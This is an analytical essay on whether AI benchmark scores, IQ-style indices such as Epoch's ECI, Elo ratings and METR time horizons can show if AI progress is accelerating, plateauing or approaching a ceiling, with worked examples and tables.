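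The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can also create a false ceiling. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories to save space.

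GPT-6 Astra also scored very differently on the two kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain but leaves more than a third of the scale unused. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore depends on which harness a forecaster counts.

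### Chains of sigmoids

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually replace it with a harder one. They want the new test to distinguish between current and future models, so they choose questions that current models mostly fail. Scores start near the bottom, rise and level off near the top. Successive benchmarks plotted together form a chain of sigmoids, and the spacing between the curves can easily be mistaken for the speed of AI progress.

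The time between one benchmark reaching 90% and the next depends partly on how much harder the new test is. Suppose the logarithm of a model's odds of success rises by 1 each year on every test, which is steady progress on that scale. If each new test is harder than the last by three years' progress, a benchmark reaches 90% every three years. But if test designers struggle to find harder questions, and the steps in difficulty shrink from three years' progress to 18 months' and then nine months', the intervals shrink by the same amounts. Progress then appears to accelerate, although the models are improving at a constant rate. If the steps in difficulty grew instead, progress would appear to slow down.

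The mix of easy and hard questions also affects how quickly scores rise. In the same example, scores on a test whose questions are all equally hard take about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90%. The rise takes longer on a test that combines easy questions with very hard ones, because models pass the easy ones early and the hard ones late.

It is difficult to compare how quickly scores rise on two benchmarks, because the tests may cover very different ranges of difficulty. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 took 14 months to climb from about 5% to 98%. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score was at most 0.5% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, and it reached 62.7% on the standard harness less than six months later. AI systems did not necessarily improve faster at unfamiliar games than at mathematics. To combine the two tests into a single trend, a forecaster has to estimate how much harder one is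 than the other. Indices such as the ECI are attempts to do this.

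## Can an IQ-style scale show how large a gain is?

An index such as the ECI gives each model a single number for its general ability, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens it to an IQ test. Such an index can show whether gains are shrinking only if ten points mean the same amount of improvement near the bottom of the scale as near the top, which a correct ranking of models does not guarantee.

A scale with this property is called an interval scale. The Celsius scale is an example, because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 80 to 90. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like finishing places in a race, where the winner may have been a tenth of a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of one method for identifying learning disabilities, argues that IQ scores are ordinal at best.

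### How test publishers build an IQ scale

A publisher gives the test to a large sample of people and finds the percentage who score at or below each number of correct answers. *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* describes the usual next step, converting these percentiles into scores using a bell curve. For IQ, the curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so someone at the 50th percentile gets 100, the 84th gets 115, and about the 98th gets 130.

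Suppose these three people answered 20, 28 and 33 questions correctly. The first 15 IQ points took eight more correct answers and the next 15 took five. The two steps are equal in IQ only because the publisher chose to fit the scores to a bell curve. In percentiles, the second step is less than half the size of the first.

*The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, points out that percentiles impose a flat distribution just as this kind of IQ score imposes a bell curve. Some other IQ scores only shift and stretch the number of correct answers. Their intervals depend on which questions the test's designers included, so they are no closer to natural units of intelligence.

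### What would an IQ of 200 mean?

The halving rule described earlier produces scores of 100, 150, 175 and 187.5, which approach a limit of 200. If these were IQs, each would correspond to how rare that score is among people.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 150 | 3.33 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 187.5 | 5.83 | 1 in 370 million |
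| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

Warne, a psychologist who works for a test publisher, notes in *What does an IQ of 200 mean* that an IQ of 200 would occur about once in 76 billion people, which is roughly nine times the number alive. Even if everyone on Earth took a perfect test, the top score would be only about 195. Warne traces the famous scores above 200 to legend or to an older definition of IQ, which divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. On that definition, a five-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has an IQ of 200.

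Real tests run out of high scorers to compare against much sooner. According to RIOT IQ's *What does an IQ of 165 mean*, scores on the current Wechsler test for adults stop at 160. Of the 2,200 children used to set the scale for the Wechsler children's test, only 16 scored 150 or more on any of its composite scales. About one person in 32,000 has an IQ of 160 or higher, so a sample of 2,200 would usually include nobody at that level.

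A claim that AI "IQ" is converging on 200 is hard to interpret. Two AI systems that both outperform every human have the same rank in the human population, even if one is far better than the other. If a scale is based on that rank, scores must bunch near the top however fast AI improves. A plateau there would result from the scale, like the plateau at 100% on a benchmark.

An AI model's score on a human IQ test has a much narrower meaning than a person's. A score of 130 means the model answered more questions correctly than about 98% of the people in the test's reference sample. For a person, the score is also evidence about other mental abilities, because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. AI models have different patterns of strengths and weaknesses, so a high score on visual puzzles is weaker evidence about the rest of a model's abilities. If the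 questions were in the model's training data, the score may not even measure how well it solves puzzles.

### Shrinking gains that grow on another scale

Suppose three successive models score 140, 150 and 155 on an ordinal scale. The gains shrink from 10 points to 5. Since only the order carries information, we can replace each score x with any other number that keeps the models in the same order. One such replacement is

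y = 2^((x − 140)/5)

which doubles y for every five points of x. The scores become 1, 4 and 8, and the gains grow from 3 to 4. Nothing about the models has changed, and both scales rank them identically.

Whether the new gains keep growing depends on how the original scores continue. If the original gains keep halving, the original scores approach 160 and the new scores approach 16. The new gains are then 3, 4, 3.3 and 2.1, so they shrink after the second step. If the original gains instead follow the harmonic rule (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the new gains are 3, 4, 4.7 and 5.3, and they grow forever. The gains in a series can therefore shrink forever on one scale while growing forever on another.

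Changing the scale can even remove a limit. If the original scores are 140, 150, 155, 157.5 and so on, halving the remaining gap to 160 each time, then replacing each score x with y = 20/(160 − x) gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which grows without bound. Switching from percentages to odds on a benchmark has the same effect.

Education researchers face this problem when they track children through school. Younger and older children take different tests, so researchers must put the scores on a common scale before they can measure progress. Suppose two pupils score 20 and 30 in their first year, and 60 and 68 two years later. The gap has narrowed from 10 points to 8. Another scale could keep the first two scores but stretch the upper range, so that 60 becomes 100 and 68 becomes 115. The gap has then widened to 15. Both scales put the four results in the same order, so the order alone doesn't show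 whether the weaker pupil is catching up.

*A Misuse of IQ Scores* criticises a method with a related flaw. The method compares a child's IQ with their scores on school achievement tests and treats a large difference as a sign of a specific learning disability. Publishers give both kinds of test the same mean and standard deviation, but that doesn't make a point on one equal to a point on the other, or make all the points on a single test equal.

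### Elo ratings

Chess ratings have a firmer basis, because their predictions can be tested in games. They rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a player of strength 6 has 3 to 1 odds of beating a player of strength 2. If A has 3 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has 2 to 1 odds of beating C, then A should have 6 to 1 odds of beating C. If a long series of games gave a very different result, a single number per player would not be enough to describe their ability.

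An Elo rating R is the logarithm of this strength s, multiplied by 400 and shifted by a constant:

R = 400 log₁₀ s + constant

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of about 120 points means odds of 2 to 1. The constants have no significance beyond helping the numbers match an earlier chess rating system, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

A given Elo difference does correspond to the same odds of winning everywhere on the scale, but that doesn't determine whether progress is linear or exponential. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and exponentially in winning odds, and both descriptions predict the same result for every game. Ord notes that researchers rarely discuss which scale is more natural, and that there may be no right answer.

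Winning odds are also an imperfect guide to skill. A chess program that almost never makes a serious mistake may have odds of millions to one against a strong human, but few people would say it understands chess millions of times better. The odds also depend on luck. In backgammon, the dice give a weaker player more chances to win, so an equally large improvement in decisions may add fewer Elo points than in chess.

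### How the ECI turns scores into intervals

The ECI treats a benchmark somewhat like an opponent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the underlying model, which is a simple form of item response theory, a set of methods for estimating people's ability and the difficulty of test questions together. Its formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases.

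Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from a score of 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Ignoring the slopes would make a quick rise on ARC-AGI look like faster progress than a slow rise on WeirdML, even if capability had grown by the same amount.

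Ho and colleagues inferred C, D and α by having a computer search for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models did not all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 link all three.

Epoch AI could set the index's numbers by convention because the formula allows two changes that leave every predicted score the same. One is adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty, and the other is doubling them all while halving every slope. Neither change affects which of two gains is larger. GPT-5, at 150 on the published index, had a capability of 2.65 in the original paper.

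### What the link function assumes

The relative size of the gains depends on the link function σ, which converts the difference between capability and difficulty into an expected score. If σ is logistic and the benchmark has a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to a gain of 4.1 capability points. A rise from 90% to 95% corresponds to 7.5 points, almost twice as much.

Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler link, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat beyond those limits. Under that link, a rise from 90% to 95% represents half as large a gain as a rise from 50% to 60%. The two versions fit the data about equally well. The straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve for 86.4%, but the logistic curve did slightly better on two standard measures for comparing statistical models.

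The two links differ most when models score close to 0% or 100%. Between those extremes the logistic curve is nearly straight, so a model tested on several benchmarks of suitable difficulty should get a similar position under either link. The newest models and the hardest benchmarks are more difficult to place. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and most results lay on the flat part of the curve.

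A more basic assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and can only move sideways or stretch. Without this assumption, we could learn nothing about intervals from the scores. Suppose we replace every capability C with 2^C, and redraw each benchmark's curve so that the score it used to assign to C is now assigned to 2^C. The redrawn curves still rise with capability and predict exactly the same scores. The same is true of any replacement that preserves the order of the models. But if the curves must keep their shared shape, then in general we can only shift or stretch the scale.

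Scores on real benchmarks do not all follow the same curve. A four-option multiple-choice test has a floor of about 25% from guessing, and faulty questions can prevent any model from reaching 100%. Scores on a benchmark with easy questions and very hard ones might level off near 50% for years before rising again. The ECI model uses only each benchmark's average score, so it cannot fit separate curves to the easy and hard questions. Statisticians can correct for known floors and ceilings, but the remaining differences between curves still affect the intervals.

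The choice of benchmarks can also change what the index measures. Researchers design new tests to separate the models available at the time, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. If Epoch AI added several hard coding benchmarks, models that are especially good at coding would probably rise on the index without improving.

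### How strong is the case for equal intervals?

Epoch AI defends the ECI as a linear scale. It says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index.

Part of this defence follows from the formula. On any one benchmark, a gain of ten ECI points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, wherever the model starts. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML. So if the formula is right, equal steps on the index have a definite meaning for benchmark performance. We can't tell from the formula whether they are equally impressive or equally useful.

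The trend is also fairly stable when the collection of benchmarks changes. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale. When they recalculated this 100 times, dropping some of the benchmarks at random each time, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on a small group of benchmarks. But every repetition used the same link function, so they didn't test whether the trend would still be a straight line with a different one.

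Agreement with other measures of AI progress doesn't establish how large a gain is either. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their index closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon. By their formula, the rise in capability from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to a time horizon about 48 times as long. But the close relationship doesn't show whether the index is the true scale and the time horizon exaggerates progress, or the time horizon is the true scale and the index compresses it.

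Researchers often choose a scale before they test for acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found a speed-up on three of four measures, first took logarithms of the time horizons to make their trend roughly linear. That is a reasonable way to look for changes in a growth rate, but "acceleration" then means that the growth rate is rising, not just that more hours are gained each year.

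### Stricter and looser alternatives

The intervals are easier to justify under a Rasch model, which requires every question to have the same slope. If one AI system is one unit more capable than another, its odds of success are about 2.7 times as high on every question, easy or hard, so the comparison doesn't depend on which questions the two systems answer. The Rasch model is mathematically the same as the Elo model, with questions in place of opponents.

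The equal-slope requirement is hard to meet. ARC-AGI's slope is more than two and a half times WeirdML's, so a Rasch model that included both would fit at least one of them badly. Researchers would have to build or select tests with nearly equal slopes, which might mean leaving out important abilities. Even then, the scale would measure only the odds of answering that kind of question correctly. A model with 100 times another model's odds of solving mathematics problems is not necessarily 100 times better at mathematics.

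Ordinal models such as Mokken scaling are at the other extreme. They assume only that more capable systems are more likely to succeed on each question. Each question can have its own curve, so these models suit a messy collection of tests much better. But they can only rank AI systems and can't measure the distances between them.

The ECI lies between the two. It allows slopes to differ but fixes the shape of the curve, so it has wider coverage than a Rasch model and more detail than a ranking. Its intervals are best treated as estimates that depend on the formula. A forecaster who finds shrinking gains on the index should refit it with several plausible link functions. If the gains shrink under all of them, the finding isn't just a result of assuming a logistic curve, though it still applies only to success on benchmarks.

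### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about AI progress stay true under any rescaling that preserves order. The simplest are about rank and timing, for example that one model is more capable than another, or that AI systems first passed a given model's level in a particular month.

The delay between developers is also the same on any scale. If one company matches another's best model eight months later, the delay is eight months. We can compare speeds too, as long as the companies cover the same range. A company that takes one year to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's is faster over that range than one that takes two. But if a company takes a year to get from GPT-3's level to GPT-4's and another year to reach GPT-5's, we can't say whether it sped up without knowing how the two gains compare in size.

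The same reasoning applies to computing power. Ho and colleagues compared how much computing power developers had needed to train models with similar capability scores. They found that the amount fell by a factor of about ten a year in the median case, but their estimates ranged from 2 to 400, and they considered the method unreliable. Still, the comparison doesn't depend on the capability scale having equal intervals, because it holds capability fixed.

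A gain is sure to be larger than another on every scale if it contains the other, but not otherwise. For example, the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-5 must exceed the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If progress halts completely, so that no new model surpasses the best existing one, the record is also flat on every scale.

An IQ-style scale cannot support claims that gains are shrinking, that progress is linear or exponential, or that one model is twice as capable as another. A true interval scale would let us say whether gains are shrinking, but "twice as capable" would also require a meaningful zero.

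A claim about a ceiling is independent of the scale only if it doesn't use the scale's numbers. "No AI system will ever outperform this one" meets that condition because it refers to a specific system instead of a score. "The scores approach 160" depends on the scale, since another scale can place the same ceiling at 16 or at infinity.

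## Does measuring AI by the length of human tasks settle the shape?

The time horizon seems to solve the problem of units. It is measured in minutes and hours, so four hours is twice two hours, and the scale has a true zero and no maximum. The time horizon of the best models grew roughly exponentially between 2019 and early 2025, doubling every 207 days by Kwa and colleagues' estimate. If hours of human work were the natural measure of capability, then capability itself would have grown roughly exponentially, and shrinking gains on other scales would only show that those scales were poorly chosen.

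### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first needs a length for every task. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The easiest tasks took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the harder tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, took eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

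Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. The horizon is the task length at which a logistic curve fitted to these results gives a 50% chance of success.

The curve is fitted to all the tasks, so results on tasks far from the crossing point also affect the horizon. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast that relies heavily on METR's data, warns that a model can get better at some tasks and receive a shorter horizon. If we recode all the short tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed as successes, its horizon falls by about 25%, because the extra successes make the best-fitting curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

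The scale has no maximum, but the longest tasks in the test take people about 30 hours. If a model completed every task, the fit would keep improving as the horizon increased, so the estimate would increase without limit.

The lengths also depend on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If contractors always took ten times as long, using their times instead of the maintainers' would multiply every horizon by ten without changing the doubling time. But if the ratio changed with the length of the task, the shape of the trend would change.

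### A test score in units of time

Across models, the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with an ordinary test score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. This is because the logarithm of the horizon plays the same role in its formula as capability does in the ECI, and when every model takes the same test, an ability estimate of this kind closely follows the total score. A linear rise in score, with each model gaining 6 points over the last, therefore appears as exponential growth when measured in hours.

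This exponential relationship is an empirical finding, because METR timed people separately from testing the models, and each 6 points could have added a fixed number of minutes instead. But the distribution of task lengths in METR's test partly explains it. If a test has about as many tasks that take one to two hours as tasks that take two to four, each doubling of the horizon brings about the same number of new tasks within reach.

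Another part of the exponential trend may come from how people work. Differences in skill and difficulty tend to multiply the time a task takes. The maintainers of METR's code were 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors, but few people would call them that much more capable, since much of the gap came from knowing the code. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model's horizon will grow exponentially when the difficulty of the tasks it can handle rises at a steady rate.

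Treating hours as amounts of capability also has strange consequences. In a later set of METR estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes exceeds Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so on this scale one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the update added 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

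Both estimates are rough, and at an 80% success rate the update adds only about 40% as much to the horizon as all earlier progress did. But the same oddity appears whenever a model more than doubles the previous model's horizon.

A longer time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't establish that an AI system is worth proportionally more. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a defender of hours as the scale could reasonably hypothesise that a system that can do jobs twice as long may be worth twice as much. But Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, although performance on both kinds improved at a similar pace.

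### Where doublings come cheap

Even in doublings, the scale may be uneven, because tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, found this by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a curve that could bend but never fall, and fitting a single curve to all 26 AI systems. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the curve was close to a straight line.

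On the flat stretch, a system that can handle four-minute tasks is almost good enough for fifteen-minute ones, so a small improvement raises its horizon by nearly two doublings. The estimates for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. On results held back from the fitting, the flexible curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of the two statisticians' measures. For most individual systems, though, the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

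They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a chart of ability, labelled in units of time, than to a chart of task length.

Fithian does not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. His result leaves open what happens above 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Further doublings would be easy if the curve flattened there and hard if it steepened.

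### Why do models fail at longer tasks?

It isn't obvious why a model that can do an eight-hour task should fail at a sixteen-hour one, if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that models have a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of failing in the next minute of work is the same however far the model has come. Minutes here are minutes of human time. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

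p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element. A model with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

Ord's curve and METR's agree at the horizon and differ most for tasks much longer than that. The table compares them for a model with a one-hour horizon, with METR's steepness β set to 1.

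| Length of task | Constant hazard | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 9% |

Ord judged by eye that the two curves fit METR's data about equally well, and he preferred his own because it has one adjustable number per model instead of two. He had not yet compared them in a formal statistical test.

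Ord's formula also predicts how much the horizon shrinks when users need greater reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap at 80%, with horizons generally four to six times shorter than at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. The team had too few tasks to measure horizons at 95% with any confidence.

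A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain the gap. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half its tasks and four hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is about 1.9 hours. A constant hazard with that horizon would give it a 5% chance of completing an eight-hour task, but the true average is 13%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. Mixtures always make success fall more slowly on long tasks, and they also shorten the 80% horizon relative to the 50% one.

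The success rate of the human professionals in METR's study fell more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would leave them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He adds that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

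Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, argues that the time a human takes on a task roughly measures how many subtasks it contains. On his account, the hazard rate is the share of possible subtasks that a model cannot yet do. A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is more likely to include one the model cannot do.

A result from Fithian fits this account better than it fits a constant chance of error. If each run's outcome depended only on task length and luck, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts by one AI system at one task should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. A system tends to succeed consistently or fail consistently at a given task, so the smooth decline in success rate with task length comes largely from averaging over different tasks.

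On either account, halving the hazard rate roughly doubles the horizon, just as halving the error rate doubled the number of consecutive steps a model could complete. METR's exponential trend is therefore equivalent to an error rate that halves at regular intervals.

Sourbut guesses that the error rate has fallen because developers have trained their models on exponentially growing amounts of relevant data. If so, horizons should grow more slowly once the amount of data does. In May 2026 he expected this "quite soon", though he was nervous about joining the many people who have predicted that AI progress was about to stall.

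### What would an infinite horizon mean?

Because the horizon is inversely proportional to the hazard rate, it becomes infinite if that rate reaches zero. Suppose five yearly models have an 8%, 6%, 4%, 2% and then 0% chance of failing in each hour of work. The failure rate falls in a straight line, but the horizons are about 8, 11, 17 and 34 hours, and then infinite.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies this point to METR's measure. An infinite horizon would mean only that a system does the kinds of task tested with perfect reliability at any length. The system might still learn inefficiently from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Ord also notes that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so an infinite horizon gives little reason to expect AI systems to build their successors in ever shorter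 cycles.

A measure based on human time can also become infinite when AI overtakes people. Suppose we rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster would need per move to beat them. That time would rise as the programs improved and become infinite once no amount of thinking was enough, even if the programs' play improved at a steady pace throughout.

### Must doublings get easier?

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the possibility of infinite horizons as a reason to expect acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors expect AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which they treat as an infinite horizon. An exponential trend is still finite at any date, so the trend must at some point become superexponential, with each doubling easier than the last.

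They concede that this depends on how we define the horizon. If an infinite horizon means doing at least as well as people at every length, the argument works. But METR's horizon is based on a model succeeding half the time, which is a different standard because people often fail at long tasks too. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded, and the human completion times come only from those. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many able mathematicians had tried and failed, so we can't say that mathematicians can do such a task in seven years. A system that completed half of all such tasks might already surpass the best humans, even though its horizon was finite.

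Another argument is that each tenfold increase in task length requires fewer new skills than the last. A one-hour project requires many skills that a six-minute task doesn't, such as planning and checking earlier work. Going from a one-day project to a ten-day one seems to require fewer, and going from one year to ten fewer still. If AI systems acquire skills at a constant rate, later doublings of task length should take less time.

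This argument is plausible but far from conclusive. Skills come in degrees, and a ten-year project may need much better judgment than a one-year project. Examples of very long projects are also scarce, so the skills they need may take longer to learn. If the hazard rate is constant, doublings don't get easier as tasks get longer, because going from one year to two requires halving the error rate, just as going from one hour to two does. Evidence that AI systems were getting better at recovering from mistakes, so that their success fell more slowly with length, would strengthen the case for easier doublings. Kokotajlo says such evidence could change his view a lot.

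Small differences in how doubling times change have enormous effects. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the times form a geometric series that adds up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that period, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% more time instead, n doublings take 40(1.1^n − 1) months. Solving for n gives the horizon after t months as a multiple of its starting value:

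(1 + t/40)^(ln 2 / ln 1.1) ≈ (1 + t/40)^7.3

For large t, this grows roughly as the 7.3th power of time. It has no ceiling, but it eventually falls behind every exponential.

| Months elapsed | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 times | 8 times | 7 times |
| 24 | 415 times | 64 times | 31 times |
| 36 | 3.8 million times | 512 times | 107 times |
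| 48 | Infinite since month 40 | 4,096 times | 309 times |
| 120 | – | 1.1 billion times | 24,000 times |

After a year, the three forecasts differ by less than a factor of two. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 spans a factor of more than ten, so we could hardly tell the forecasts apart from one year of results. In the last column, the horizon's yearly gains grow when measured in hours but shrink when measured in doublings.

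The date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon. A model that starts at 15 seconds and one that starts at 15 hours both reach infinity after 40 months. Such a forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling is 10% faster, rather than on the current level of AI.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is less rigid than this example. Users can choose whether doublings get easier, stay the same or get harder. The model also ties doublings to effective compute instead of the calendar, so a slowdown in investment can delay them. The choice of how difficulty changes still has a large effect on the forecast. With Kokotajlo's preferred settings in December 2025, the model predicted that AI would fully automate coding in 2029. Switching to a pure exponential moved the date to 2034, or to 2030 if he also assumed the faster doubling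 time of about four months seen in recent models.

It is doubtful whether the date should move so much. The argument from infinite horizons is about how capability translates into hours, and is no reason to expect capability itself to arrive sooner. The forecast moves because the model defines automated coding partly by a required horizon, which a steeper curve reaches earlier. The model uses this definition because a very long horizon would be direct evidence that a system can replace programmers. But if we change our view of what a long horizon means, the required horizon should change too. Kokotajlo accepts that he may not be entitled to hold it fixed when he switches curves, and is unsure whether one month is enough or the right figure is closer to 100 years.

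Longer tasks could show whether doublings are getting easier, but each doubling of task length roughly doubles the cost of timing people. Fithian thinks it is hard to extend the test beyond its present range. Kokotajlo worried that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody could then tell whether horizons were heading for infinity or still growing at a steady exponential rate.

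## Can data reveal a ceiling before it is reached?

Suppose time horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, and the best model has reached 5 hours. At that point, the only sign of the ceiling is how far the horizon has fallen below its initial exponential trend.

Call the ceiling K and the present value h. On a logistic curve, h = KE/(1 + E), where E grows exponentially over time. Long before the inflection point, E is tiny and the curve is almost exactly KE. Solving for E gives h/(K − h), so an exponential with the same early growth now stands at

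KE = h/(1 − h/K)

With h at 5 hours and K at 100, this is 5.26 hours, about 5% more than the logistic value.

| Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached | Logistic now | Exponential now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 1% | 5 hours | 5.05 hours |
| 100 hours | 5% | 5 hours | 5.26 hours |
| 50 hours | 10% | 5 hours | 5.56 hours |
| 20 hours | 25% | 5 hours | 6.67 hours |
| 10 hours | 50% | 5 hours | 10 hours |

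The two curves differ by a factor of two only when the horizon is halfway to its ceiling.

Measurements of time horizons are much too rough to detect a 5% difference. METR has revised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more than once, and in January 2026 the estimate was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. If the ceiling were 100 hours and the true horizon 320 minutes, the exponential curve would be at 338 minutes, well inside that interval.

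Averaging over many models would reduce the error, but it would take roughly 200 models at this level to make a 5% shortfall twice the standard error of the average. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the early growth rate is known exactly. METR gives every model the same tasks, so some of the error is shared and would not average out.

Estimating the ceiling from the present value also magnifies any error. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* gives formulas for how far a logistic curve moves when one of its constants changes. When a curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, raising the ceiling by 1% raises the present value by only about 0.05%. A 1% error in the measured horizon therefore produces an error of about 20% in the ceiling. If we knew the exponential stood at exactly 5.26 hours, a reading of 4.95 hours would imply a ceiling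 of 83 hours, and a reading of 5.05 hours would imply 125. A reading of 5.3 hours would be above the exponential, so no ceiling would fit it.

### Trade-offs within a fit

A logistic curve is defined by its ceiling, its early growth rate and the date of its inflection point. The curve is nearly exponential at first, so early data mainly determine the growth rate and height of that exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves both almost unchanged. If the horizon is 5 hours and its early doubling time is four months, the inflection point is about 17 months away with a ceiling of 100 hours and about 31 months away with a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

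In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues plotted the fitting error for many combinations of ceiling and inflection date. With early data, a vast range of combinations fitted equally well. As more data arrived, the good fits narrowed to a long, narrow band of combinations, and only later to a single point.

The growth rate can also compensate for a wrong ceiling. The three curves below all pass through 0.65 hours three periods ago and 5 hours now.

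| Ceiling | Early growth per period | Two periods ago | One period ago | Next period | Three periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 times | 1.29 hours | 2.54 hours | 9.9 hours | 38 hours |
| 100 hours | 2.00 times | 1.30 hours | 2.56 hours | 9.5 hours | 30 hours |
| 15 hours | 2.22 times | 1.38 hours | 2.76 hours | 7.9 hours | 13 hours |

Over the observed range, the curves never differ by more than 9%. Three periods later, the highest forecast is three times the lowest.

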